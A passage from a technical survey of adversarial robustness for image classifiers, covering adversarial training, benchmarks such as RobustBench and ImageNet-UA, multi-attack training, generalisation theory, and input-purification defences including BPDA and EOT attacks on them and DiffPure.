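$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x_i' \in \mathcal{S}(x_i)} L\big(f_\theta(x_i'),\, y_i\big).$$

The inner maximisation represents the attacker, who chooses the version of training image $x_i$ with the highest loss from the permitted set $\mathcal{S}(x_i)$ around it. The outer minimisation represents the defender, who adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that even this worst version gets its correct label $y_i$. If $\mathcal{S}(x_i)$ contains only $x_i$, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

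Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so defenders use PGD to approximate the solution. In the usual recipe for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, the defender runs ten PGD steps of size 2/255 on each batch of training images, keeping the total perturbation within 8/255, and then updates the network's weights on the attacked images. The defender runs a new attack for each batch because the network changes with every update. With these attack steps, a training iteration takes about nine times as much computation as a normal one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

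Mądry and colleagues justify the weight update with Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation. It implies that the defender can use the ordinary gradient with respect to the weights, taken at the true worst-case image, without working out how that image would change as the weights change. PGD finds only an approximate maximum and real networks are not perfectly smooth, so the theorem gives a reason to expect the method to work but does not prove that it does.

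Many current recipes use a variant called TRADES, which separates accuracy from stability:

$$L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{x' \in \mathcal{S}(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second term, which does not use the label, measures how far an attack can shift the predicted probabilities from those for the clean image. A larger $\beta$ makes the classifier more robust but less accurate on clean images.

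### Why it has outlasted other defences

Adversarial training produces an ordinary network with no input filter and no randomness, and the attacker can compute its exact gradients, so AutoAttack runs on it without modification. A good score is therefore fairly likely to reflect the network's robustness, whereas many competing defences scored well only because they obstructed the attack.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) gives a recent example. In 2025, Yagoda and colleagues proposed skipping adversarial training and putting a simple classification head on the frozen internal features of a diffusion model. The features come from a noised copy of the image, so the attacker sees a different gradient every time. Robust accuracy dropped substantially once the attack averaged its gradients over many draws of the noise, a technique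 called expectation over transformation (EOT). With the noise held fixed, such features resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network, but they still needed adversarial training to be competitive.

*Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) proposes a way of cleaning images and argues for it over adversarial training. But in its tests with two attacks, PGD with EOT and AutoAttack, at the same distance limit, the adversarially trained models generalised better from one attack to the other than the purification methods did.

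Adversarial training dominates RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, but this is weaker evidence of its superiority than it looks. RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness or an optimisation loop at test time, because adaptive attacks have broken many of them and testing them properly takes a lot of resources. Huang and colleagues point out that the competitive entries therefore all rely on adversarial training. The rule is reasonable, but it excludes most purification defences, so the leaderboard cannot show that adversarial training beats them.

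### Scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench in July 2026. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, the most robust model has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unattacked images. On ImageNet, where the usual limit is 4/255, a transformer called Swin-L leads with 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy. Both models date from 2024, and the leaderboard has no newer entries.

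Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 has come from more training data. Adversarial training suffers from robust overfitting, where robust accuracy on test images begins to fall while the training loss is still dropping and clean accuracy holds steady. More images help, and a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 alone can generate millions of them. Huang and colleagues list 55.27% robust accuracy for a standard convolutional network (WideResNet-34-10) trained without synthetic images. A slightly shallower network, WideResNet-28-10, reached 63.35% with 1 million synthetic images and 67.31% with 20 million. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.62% to 92.44%. The runs with more data were also much longer, so the gains are not due to the added images alone.

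Huang and colleagues also use what the diffusion model has learned internally. During training, a small extra network $g$ translates the classifier's features for the attacked image, $h(x')$, into the feature space of a frozen diffusion model, and the loss rewards agreement with the diffusion model's own features $h_{\mathrm{diff}}$ for a lightly noised copy $x_t$ of the clean image:

$$L_{\mathrm{total}} = L_{\mathrm{AT}} - \lambda \cos\big(g(h(x')),\, h_{\mathrm{diff}}(x_t)\big).$$

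Here $L_{\mathrm{AT}}$ is the adversarial training loss. Since the defender discards $g$ and the diffusion model after training, the finished classifier runs no slower. On ImageNet, a convolutional network called ConvNeXt-B scored 49.40% with plain adversarial training, 54.34% with 4 million synthetic images added, and 56.42% with the feature matching as well. Its clean accuracy rose from 71.91% to 76.30% across these three setups. On CIFAR-10 with 50 million synthetic images, the feature matching improved a vision transformer slightly, from 71.31% to 72.03%.

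The other recent route is to attack the model during pre-training. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, did this with CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions and can then classify a picture by choosing among captions that name the classes. They trained it on web-scale data, using PGD attacks of two to four steps to make pictures match the wrong captions. Without training on ImageNet's labels, the model classified 74.8% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly and 60.0% under attack at 4/255. The best earlier robust CLIP model, which was adversarially trained only briefly at the end, classified 42.5% correctly under attack. Wang and colleagues followed the test procedure of earlier work on CLIP, so the 60.0% is not directly comparable with RobustBench scores.

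Scale alone probably won't bring classifiers to human-level robustness, even against attacks bounded by a pixel norm. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million synthetic images in 2024 and reached 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Their scaling laws predicted a plateau near 90%, and they estimated that matching people would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, compared with a little over $10^{21}$ for their best model. They also judged that about a tenth of the attacked images no longer fitted their labels, so some of the remaining gap comes from the test rather than the model.

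Robustness papers usually report clean accuracy but not what the same network would score after ordinary training, so Bunzel supplied the comparison. Clean accuracy across the 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models averaged 8.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinarily trained models with the same or closest architecture. On CIFAR-10, it averaged 7.9 points lower across the 41 models with an exact match. Only one ImageNet model beat its ordinary counterpart, by 0.39 points.

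### Other strengths, other norms, other attacks

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) compares models trained at different PGD limits and finds that robustness carries over poorly even between attacks that differ only in strength. Models trained on weak attacks remain vulnerable to strong ones, while models trained on strong attacks are less accurate on clean and weakly attacked images. Redesigned losses such as TRADES improve this only marginally.

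Leaderboard gains under one norm do not always carry over to another. Huang and colleagues tested their L-infinity-trained models under both L-infinity and L2 attacks. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with 20 million synthetic images scored 67.31% under L-infinity attacks and 70.25% under L2 attacks. A much larger WideResNet trained with 50 million images scored 70.69% and 69.78%, a gain of about three points under L-infinity but a loss of about half a point under L2. On ImageNet, synthetic data raised a vision transformer's L-infinity score from 51.62% to 54.88% but lowered its L2 score from 53.26% to 50.75%. Adding feature matching raised the L2 score to 55.81%, which suggests that the drop came from the training recipe and was avoidable.

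Attacks of a different kind from those used in training do far more damage. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained CIFAR-10 models against attacks bounded in one norm and tested them on twelve attacks. The L2-trained model kept 70.0% accuracy under the L2 attack, 33.7% under a bounded recolouring attack and 0.8% under StAdv, a warping attack from Xiao and colleagues (2018). Its average accuracy over all twelve attacks was 44.3%, compared with 48.7% for an L-infinity-trained model.

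Those averages don't account for an attacker who fails with one method and tries another. When Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues counted an image as safe only if the model classified it correctly under all twelve attacks, the scores were 0.1% and 1.3%.

### ImageNet-UA

The most systematic test of this kind on ImageNet is ImageNet-UA, from *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019). The paper's 2023 revision uses a different and much larger set of attacks, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. The revised suite has nineteen attacks outside the pixel norms, eighteen of them new.

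All nineteen have the same construction. A differentiable function $A$ takes the picture $x$ and some latent variables $\delta$ and produces an altered picture. The attacker has white-box access and runs PGD on $\delta$ instead of on the pixels:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(A(x,\delta)),\, y\big).$$

In the Snow attack, for example, $\delta$ sets the intensity of individual snowflakes. A limit on $\delta$ controls how heavy the snow gets but does not limit the pixel distance. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, has an average accuracy of 55.2% when the attack settings are chosen at random, but only 1.6% when they are optimised.

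Eight core attacks make up the benchmark, chosen for diversity and for their effect on models of all sizes. The other eleven, among them fog, motion blur, whirlpools and prison bars, are there for tuning a defence and for fuller tests. Defenders may not use the test attacks in training, and they must let the attacker compute gradients. The score, UA2 (Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy), is the average accuracy over the set $\mathbf{A}$ of core attacks, each at its own fixed strength $\varepsilon_A$:

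$$\mathrm{UA2} = \frac{1}{|\mathbf{A}|} \sum_{A \in \mathbf{A}} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_A, f).$$

The attacks come in low, medium and high strengths, and "UA2" on its own refers to medium. At medium strength, the majority vote of four human raters was correct for 91.2% of attacked images, compared with 95.4% of clean ones. The Glitch attack was an outlier, at 80.2%.

Kaufmann and colleagues report these accuracies, in per cent, for three ResNet-50 models:

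| Test | What the attack does | Standard training | L-infinity training, 8/255 | L2 training, radius 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | nothing | 76.1 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| JPEG | perturbs the picture's JPEG encoding | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 |
| Elastic | warps the picture | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Wood | overlays distorted concentric rings | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 |
| Glitch | greys the picture and shifts colours within horizontal bars | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
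| Kaleidoscope | overlays coloured polygons | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Pixel | makes blocks of the picture coarser | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| Snow | adds snowflakes | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Gabor | overlays a patterned noise | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| **UA2** | average of the eight attacks | **1.6** | **10.0** | **13.9** |

Adversarial training gives some robustness to unseen attacks, but not much. The better of the two robust models still fails on about six in seven attacked images, and it has lost 20 points of clean accuracy. The returns also diminish as the L2 training radius grows. Raising it from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 6.7 points and raises UA2 by 1.7 points.

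Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that L2 training is the stronger baseline and that the common practice of training and testing with L-infinity may be misleading. The table supports this less firmly than the overall averages suggest, because nearly all of the L2 model's advantage comes from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the L-infinity model averages 10.4% and the L2 model 10.2%.

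A classifier can get some of the gain without training on attacks. CutMix, which trains on pictures with a patch pasted in from another picture, gave a ResNet-50 a UA2 of 6.1% and raised its clean accuracy to 78.6%. L2 adversarial training with a radius of 1 gave a UA2 of 6.4% and a clean accuracy of 69.1%.

UA2 scores are upper bounds, like any other robust accuracy, and perhaps loose ones for models trained without attacks. The suite relies on PGD with fixed step sizes, the method whose failures Croce and Hein traced. Kaufmann and colleagues tested two models with ordinary pixel attacks at 4/255. Switching from PGD to two of AutoAttack's components lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 38.9% to 33.8%. The same switch lowered the accuracy of DINOv2, a transformer without adversarial training that has the highest UA2 in the paper (27.7%), from 15.3% to 0.0%. If the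 core attacks have the same weakness, UA2 understates the advantage of adversarial training.

UA2 is an average, so it also doesn't measure robustness against an attacker who picks the best method for each picture. Its attacks are milder than the diffusion attacks because each has a strength limit, but cruder because the polygons and snowflakes are plain to see. Brown and colleagues' contest would accept such images, but Fazlija and colleagues' definition would exclude any that people notice have been modified.

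### Training within a perceptual distance

Laidlaw and colleagues' reply to the transfer problem was to enlarge the training set of attacks until it covers most changes people would not notice. Their perceptual adversarial training keeps the min-max objective and replaces the pixel limit with $d(x,x') \le \epsilon$, where $d$ is their version of LPIPS. The inner attack becomes harder to compute. PGD under an L-infinity limit only has to clip each value, but there is no such shortcut for returning an image to within a given LPIPS distance. One of their attacks therefore puts the limit into the objective as a penalty:

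$$\max_{x'} \; L\big(f(x'), y\big) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x,x') - \epsilon\big).$$

Laidlaw and colleagues reported that their model was more than twice as accurate as the next best model against a combination of five attacks, none of them used in training. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, object to calling those attacks unseen, because the LPIPS attack used in training was the strongest tested and its permitted set contains a large part of theirs. On this view, the experiment shows that training on a broad, strong attack protects against narrower and weaker ones, which is useful but less surprising. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* concludes that perceptual training, too, works only against the attacks used in training.

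ImageNet-UA is a more independent test. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with perceptual training scored a UA2 of 26.2%, against 25.0% for L2 training and 17.5% for L-infinity training. The sweeping version of the criticism is therefore wrong, but perceptual training gained only 1.2 points over plain L2 training. The perceptual model also had higher clean accuracy than the L2 model, 75.0% against 71.6%, though both were well below the 88.7% from ordinary training.

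For unrestricted attacks, the remaining question is how large $\epsilon$ can be. Changing a shirt from bright red to dark maroon may well exceed any perceptual limit that a classifier can learn to withstand, in which case the change is again outside the set covered by training.

### Training on several attacks at once

Instead of one broad attack, a defender can train on a list of narrow ones. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways of doing so in 2019. For $K$ attacks $P_1, \dots, P_K$, the losses for one image are

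$$L_{\mathrm{avg}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} L\big(f(P_k(x)), y\big), \qquad L_{\mathrm{max}} = \max_{k}\, L\big(f(P_k(x)), y\big).$$

Both require running every attack on every image. Drawing one attack at random for each batch takes less compute. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues compared these approaches on CIFAR-10 with four attacks (L2, L-infinity, StAdv and recolouring), and added their own method, which trains against the attacks one after another.

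| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under the worst of the four attacks (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 attack only | 91.2 | 1.2 | 8.7 |
| All four, maximum loss | 84.3 | 37.4 | 61.1 |
| All four, average loss | 87.8 | 30.4 | 51.6 |
| One random attack per batch | 86.3 | 30.8 | 13.2 |
| One after another, with a penalty on output changes | 87.6 | 34.9 | 26.9 |

There is little reason to use the average loss, since the random option matches it in a quarter of the time. Learning attacks in sequence suits a defender who hears of a new attack after deployment, but the network loses robustness to earlier attacks. Brief training on StAdv alone cut the L2-trained model's accuracy under L2 attacks from 69.7% to 45.5%. With the penalty, it fell only to 62.2%. On CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training on all the attacks from scratch outperformed the sequential method.

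All these models were tested on the same attacks they were trained on. The evidence on unseen attacks comes mainly from the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-UA. Kaufmann and colleagues used it to test Meta Noise Generation, in which a second network learns to generate training noise to help the classifier resist attacks under several pixel norms at once. Its UA2 was 51.1%, compared with 39.8% for L-infinity training, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher (88.9% against 86.5%).

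Some methods that take less compute are competitive with training on several norms. A WideResNet trained on a single norm at 4/255, with 50 million diffusion-generated images, scored 51.5% on the same test and 92.4% on clean images. Adding PixMix, which blends training pictures with fractals and similar patterns, to L-infinity training at 8/255 raised UA2 from 41.4% to 47.4% and clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1%. Making the training images more varied seems to help against unseen attacks about as much as making the training attacks more varied.

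*Generalist++* (2025) trains several base learners on different tasks and merges them into one model. The merged model handles corruptions it was not trained on, such as noise and blur, better than the baselines do. However, robustness to random corruptions is a poor predictor of robustness to attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues' L2-trained ResNet-50 did far better than the ordinary ResNet-50 against optimised attacks but worse on a standard corruption benchmark, with an error score of 89.0 against 76.7.

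### Training on the images of an unrestricted attack

The most direct response is to use unrestricted examples in the inner maximisation. Chen, Gao and colleagues tried this with their diffusion attack, AdvDiffuser, and report that adversarial training with its images further improved robustness to attacks under threat models not used in training.

The obstacle to adversarial training on AdvDiffuser images is the compute it needs. PGD training already needs about ten gradient calculations per image. AdvDiffuser runs a complete denoising process with a PGD attack after each step, and following the min-max objective faithfully would mean repeating that process for every batch as the network changes. Training is feasible if the defender generates the images once and reuses them, but the attacker can run AdvDiffuser again on the finished classifier, and the defender's images will be out of date.

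### What theory says about unforeseen attacks

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal ask when training on a source threat model $S$ should protect against a target $T$ that the defender doesn't know. They call $T$ unforeseen only if it permits everything $S$ permits and more. Let $L_S(f)$ and $L_T(f)$ be the model's expected worst-case losses under the two. The gap between them depends on how far an attack can move the model's internal features. For a feature extractor $h$ and a threat model $N$ that allows the images $N(x)$, they define the variation

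$$\mathcal{V}(h, N) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max\big\{\|h(u) - h(v)\|_2 : u, v \in N(x)\big\}\Big].$$

Suppose that the final layers change their output by at most $\sigma$ per unit of change in the features, and that the loss changes by at most $\rho$ per unit of change in the output. Then

$$L_T(f) - L_S(f) \le \rho\,\sigma\,\mathcal{V}(h, T).$$

The idea of the proof is that if no permitted alteration changes the features much, none can change the loss much. With $\rho = 1$, $\sigma = 2$ and a variation of 0.3, the unforeseen attack can raise the loss by at most 0.6.

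The defender cannot compute $\mathcal{V}(h,T)$ without knowing $T$. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal therefore assume that an "expansion function" links the two variations, so that shrinking $\mathcal{V}(h,S)$ also shrinks $\mathcal{V}(h,T)$. They add $\mathcal{V}(h,S)$ to the training loss as a penalty. Combined with perceptual training, the penalty improved robust accuracy against LPIPS-based attacks by 21%. On the 100-class ImageNet-UA test, Kaufmann and colleagues found that the penalty raised UA2 from 26.2% to 29.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 69.4%.

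Most unseen attacks are not supersets of the training attack. A warp, for instance, does not include every small pixel change. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues bound the gap between any two attacks, whether or not one is a superset of the other. Their bound is a constant times the sum of two distances, plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows. Each distance is how far one of the attacks can move the classifier's output scores from those for the clean image. A defender can penalise only the distance for the known attack and has to hope that this also reduces the distance for the unseen one.

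On CIFAR-10, this penalty sometimes improves accuracy under unseen attacks. Adding it when training only on L2 attacks raised accuracy from 2.1% to 48.2% under StAdv, and from 1.2% to 31.3% under the worst of the four attacks. Clean accuracy dropped by less than two points, and training time doubled. With a weaker penalty, accuracy under the worst of twelve attacks rose only from 0.1% to 5.9%.

None of this theory guarantees much against unrestricted attacks. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal expect their bound to be large, possibly infinite, for "unreasonable threat models", such as unbounded perturbations. If $T(x)$ contains every picture that people would label "shirt", its variation includes the distance between any two shirts in the classifier's feature space, and a penalty computed on changes of 8/255 does little to limit that distance.

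## The case for cleaning the input, from JPEG compression to diffusion models

An adversarially trained classifier mainly resists the kinds of attack included in its training. A defender who doesn't want to guess the attack can leave the classifier $f$ unchanged and add a step $g$ that cleans each input $x$ first, so that the system outputs $f(g(x))$. If $g$ removes what the attacker added and keeps the object, it no longer matters how the attacker made the image.

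Cleaning the input doesn't require retraining the classifier, and one cleaner can serve many classifiers. In DiffPure, Nie and colleagues put a single diffusion model in front of three ordinary ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional and one transformer. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 40.9% to 44.4%, which was 3.0 to 7.7 points higher than the best adversarially trained model in their comparison for each architecture. The cleaner also needs no examples of the attack. Under the warping attack StAdv on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 55.0% with purification, against 4.8% for a model trained on L-infinity attacks and 46.4% for one with perceptual training. Stronger attacks have since lowered DiffPure's scores a good deal.

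Real attackers often don't know what defence they face, and cleaning does very well against such attackers. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran three query attacks and a transfer attack on classifiers of house-number digits, with the attacker knowing nothing about the cleaner. The best adversarially trained model averaged 81.4% accuracy. An ordinary classifier behind DiffPure averaged 92.2%, close to its 93.9% on clean images. But white-box attackers have beaten nearly every cleaner that needs little compute.

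### JPEG, fewer colour levels, smoothing and random resizing

JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, rewrites each block as a sum of smooth and fine wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually more coarsely for the fine ones. Many fine patterns round to zero, and a faint adversarial pattern may vanish with them. Bit-depth reduction rounds the colour values instead. With three bits per channel, only eight levels remain, each covering 32 of the original values, so rounding removes an attack's change from 120 to 126. But a change from 124 to 130 crosses a boundary between levels, and rounding increases the difference from 6 to 32.

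Smoothing evens out fine detail. In one version, total variance minimisation, the defender drops random pixels and fills the picture in again with as little variation between neighbours as the remaining pixels allow. Random resizing is meant to disrupt adversarial patterns, which depend on exact pixel positions. A 2018 defence scales each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then pads it at random to 331.

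These methods looked good at first. Guo and colleagues (2018) tested JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction, cropping, total variance minimisation and a method that rebuilds the image from patches of clean pictures. The strongest kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet under attack, and they attributed much of this to the attacker not knowing the random choices made at test time.

### Obfuscated gradients, BPDA and EOT

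All these operations hinder an attacker who follows gradients, and this turned out to be most of their effect. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design necessarily deprives the attacker of useful gradients. Rounding does this because it is a step function, so its gradient is zero or undefined everywhere. Randomness does it because the gradient for one random draw may be misleading for the next. A long chain of computations can also do it by making the gradient vanish or explode.

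Their answer to rounding is the Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). A cleaner is supposed to return nearly the same picture, $g(x) \approx x$, so the attacker runs it normally on the way forward and pretends on the way back that it did nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

For bit-depth reduction, this means approximating the staircase function with a straight diagonal line on the backward pass. Each attack step is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more of them, but the errors mostly average out. Where $g$ changes the image too much for this approximation, the attacker can substitute any smooth function that behaves roughly like $g$, again only on the backward pass.

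Against randomness, the attacker averages. Expectation over transformation (EOT) optimises the expected result over the defence's random choices $t$, drawn from a distribution $T$:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, f(t(x)) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x)) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x f(t_k(x)).$$

The attacker only needs to know the distribution of the random transformations. With random resizing, for instance, the attacker averages the gradient over $K$ different sizes and paddings and moves in that direction, which yields an image that fools the classifier at nearly any size.

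Random resizing had kept 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack its proponents tried, and they had dismissed an attack over more random choices as computationally impossible. EOT reduced its accuracy to 0.0%. BPDA and EOT together reduced accuracy to 0% for the five transformations of Guo and colleagues, at the smallest perturbation the original paper had considered. The accuracy of PixelDefend, an early purifier that used a generative model to look for a more probable picture near the input, fell from 46% to 9% on CIFAR-10. In all, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, while the other two used adversarial training. The researchers' attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

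The same paper lists three symptoms that should make a tester suspicious: a single gradient step works better than many, an attack without access to the defence beats one with full access, or an attacker with no limit on the change does not always succeed. The last is suspicious because such an attacker could simply replace the picture.

For cleaners that are both random and hard to differentiate, Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, combine the two techniques:

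$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_{\hat x_k}\, L\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} f(\hat x_j),\; y\Big), \qquad \hat x_k \sim T(x).$$

In the BPDA+EOT attack, the attacker cleans the image $K$ times, averages the classifier's outputs, and applies the resulting gradients to the uncleaned image as though the cleaner were absent. It became a common test for purifiers and was at the time the strongest known attack on preprocessing defences, though it no longer is.

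### Nine defences re-measured in 2022

Later cleaners used more computation per image, typically to run an optimisation at test time. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-measured nine such defences. Seven alter the input, and two adjust the network's internal computation. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity attacks at 8/255, except in the second row, where the limit is 2/255.

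| What the defence does at test time | Reported | Re-measured | Classifier alone | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes features through an iteratively solved layer | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Corrects the network's internal values | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| Shifts the image to raise the loss summed over all classes | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Shifts the image to raise confidence in the predicted class | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
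| Makes predictions agree across altered copies of the image | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Takes one gradient step on a learned objective | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| Lowers the probability of attack given by a detector | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Compares altered copies with other images and restores consistency | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Adds noise, then denoises with a learned model | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

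(The 34.5% is Croce and colleagues' own rerun of the original test; the paper that proposed the defence gave 50%.)

Every re-measured figure is lower than the reported one. Four of the defences make an already robust classifier slightly worse and multiply its running time by up to 407. Raising confidence in the predicted class cannot help, because it doesn't change which class the network predicts. It only flattens the loss that an attacker tries to increase. A query attack that used only the predicted labels did equally well whether or not confidence was raised.

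Some of the inflated figures came from a mistake in using AutoAttack, which returns the original picture when it fails. Two of the papers ran it on a robust classifier, where it often fails, and then passed the results to the full defence, so most of their "attacked" images were clean. When tested instead on images that at least raised the classifier's loss, the iteratively solved layer's accuracy dropped from 60.9% to 52.2%.

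The defence in the last row is a close relative of diffusion purification. Its proponents had tested it with BPDA, but Croce and colleagues noticed that they could compute its gradients directly. Their attack used these gradients, averaged over 200 random draws at each step, and halved the defence's accuracy to 33.7%. The undefended classifier's accuracy was 0.0%, so the defence removed some of the attack even when the attacker had its gradients.

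### The reply from learned compression

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) retested compression against stronger attacks and found that some compression defences are hard to break. They compared codecs (programs that compress and restore a picture) by realism, meaning how closely the restored pictures match the distribution of natural images. A realistic codec discards the exact texture of a tree's leaves and invents plausible leaves in its place, whereas JPEG leaves visible blocks. The invented detail may cover up an adversarial pattern, and the classifier receives the sort of picture it was trained on.

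Two neural codecs, CRDR and MRIC, have an adjustable realism setting, which allows a fairly clean test of how realism affects robustness. The test used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255, and each codec faced the most effective of several attacks. Raising the realism setting increased accuracy from 16.3% to 34.5% for CRDR and from 26.7% to 39.0% for MRIC. Accuracy with JPEG was 5.2%.

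Those attacks took only ten PGD steps. With 400 steps, on a subset of 5,000 images, CRDR had 19.2% accuracy at high realism and 7.7% at low realism. Most of the drop came in the first 50 steps, and going from 200 to 400 changed little, so these figures are probably close to the lowest accuracy this attack can reach. Part of the advantage of high realism is that it harms clean images less (62.0% clean accuracy against 46.1%), but it also keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy under attack (31% against 17%). Realism therefore seems to help, although the level of protection is low.

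Testing a defence with a single attack can badly overstate its robustness, as results for Hyperprior, an older neural codec, show. Under white-box PGD at 8/255, accuracy with Hyperprior was 78.7%, the same as on clean images. An attack on the classifier alone, made without knowledge of the codec, reduced accuracy to 27.2%, and BPDA with a neural network approximating the codec reduced it to 0.02%. When Räber and colleagues replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers, PGD was about as effective as before, so the gradient had contained almost no useful information.

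They also put CRDR in front of eleven leading models from RobustBench, and it lowered the accuracy of every one. Athalye and colleagues had likewise found that adding PixelDefend to adversarial training gave no benefit. Nie and colleagues did report a gain from purifying images for an adversarially trained classifier, so diffusion models might still help such classifiers. Räber and colleagues left out diffusion-based codecs, the most realistic kind, because attacking them takes too much computation.

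### DiffPure, step by step

DiffPure, the purifier of Nie and colleagues, uses an off-the-shelf diffusion model. It adds noise to the incoming image $x_a$ in a single step, up to a chosen level $t^*$ on a scale from 0 (the untouched picture) to 1 (pure noise). Nie and colleagues set $t^*$ to 0.1 for L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 for those on ImageNet. At $t^* = 0.1$, with the standard noise schedule, the noise has a standard deviation of about 43 on the 0–255 colour scale, while an attacker under the usual limit can change a value by at most 8.

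The model then denoises in many small steps. Going back by a short interval $h$ changes the image to

$$x(t-h) \approx x(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\,h\,\big[x(t) + 2\,s_\theta(x(t),t)\big] + \sqrt{\beta(t)\,h}\;z,$$

where $\beta(t)$ is the rate at which the forward process adds noise and $z$ is a little fresh noise. The score $s_\theta$ is the model's predicted noise with its sign reversed and rescaled, and it points towards images that are more probable at that noise level. At $t=0$ the result goes to the classifier, which treats it like any other photograph.

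Earlier defences cleaned images with GANs, which worked less well than diffusion models. When a classifier that detects eyeglasses in portraits was attacked using BPDA+EOT with perturbations of up to 16/255, its accuracy was between 10.8% and 75.0% with GAN-based cleaners and up to 90.6% with DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model.

On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, DiffPure scored 70.6% when it denoised with fresh noise and 39.9% without it, with similar clean accuracy. Nie and colleagues took this as evidence that randomness makes the defence robust. Li and colleagues later used a stronger attack and measured 45.8% with the fresh noise and 41.2% without it. Most of the original 31-point gap probably arose because the randomness hindered AutoAttack.

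### How much noise, and what the theory covers

The argument for purification is that noise drowns the attack and the denoiser then leads the picture back to the distribution of natural images. Nie and colleagues support it with a theorem. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of clean images after noise of level $t$, and $q_t$ the same for attacked images. Then the KL divergence, a measure of how different the two distributions are, never increases as the noise grows:

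$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t} D_{KL}(p_t \,\|\, q_t) \le 0.$$

The theorem is true, but noise brings any two distributions closer together, including pictures of cats and pictures of dogs. The theorem doesn't establish whether noise removes the attack before it removes the content that determines the label, and a purified picture can look natural but show the wrong animal. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, call this a purification error and point out that the theorem doesn't exclude it.

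A second theorem limits how far the purified image $\hat x$ can end up from the clean original $x$. With high probability,

$$\|\hat x - x\| \le \|\epsilon_a\| + R, \qquad R = C_1\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1} + C_2\,\gamma.$$

Here $\epsilon_a$ is the attacker's change, $\gamma$ grows with the noise level, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. $R$ is the extra error that adding noise can introduce. The bound is never smaller than $\|\epsilon_a\|$, so it can't show that purification removes any of the attacker's change. It does explain why more noise is not always better.

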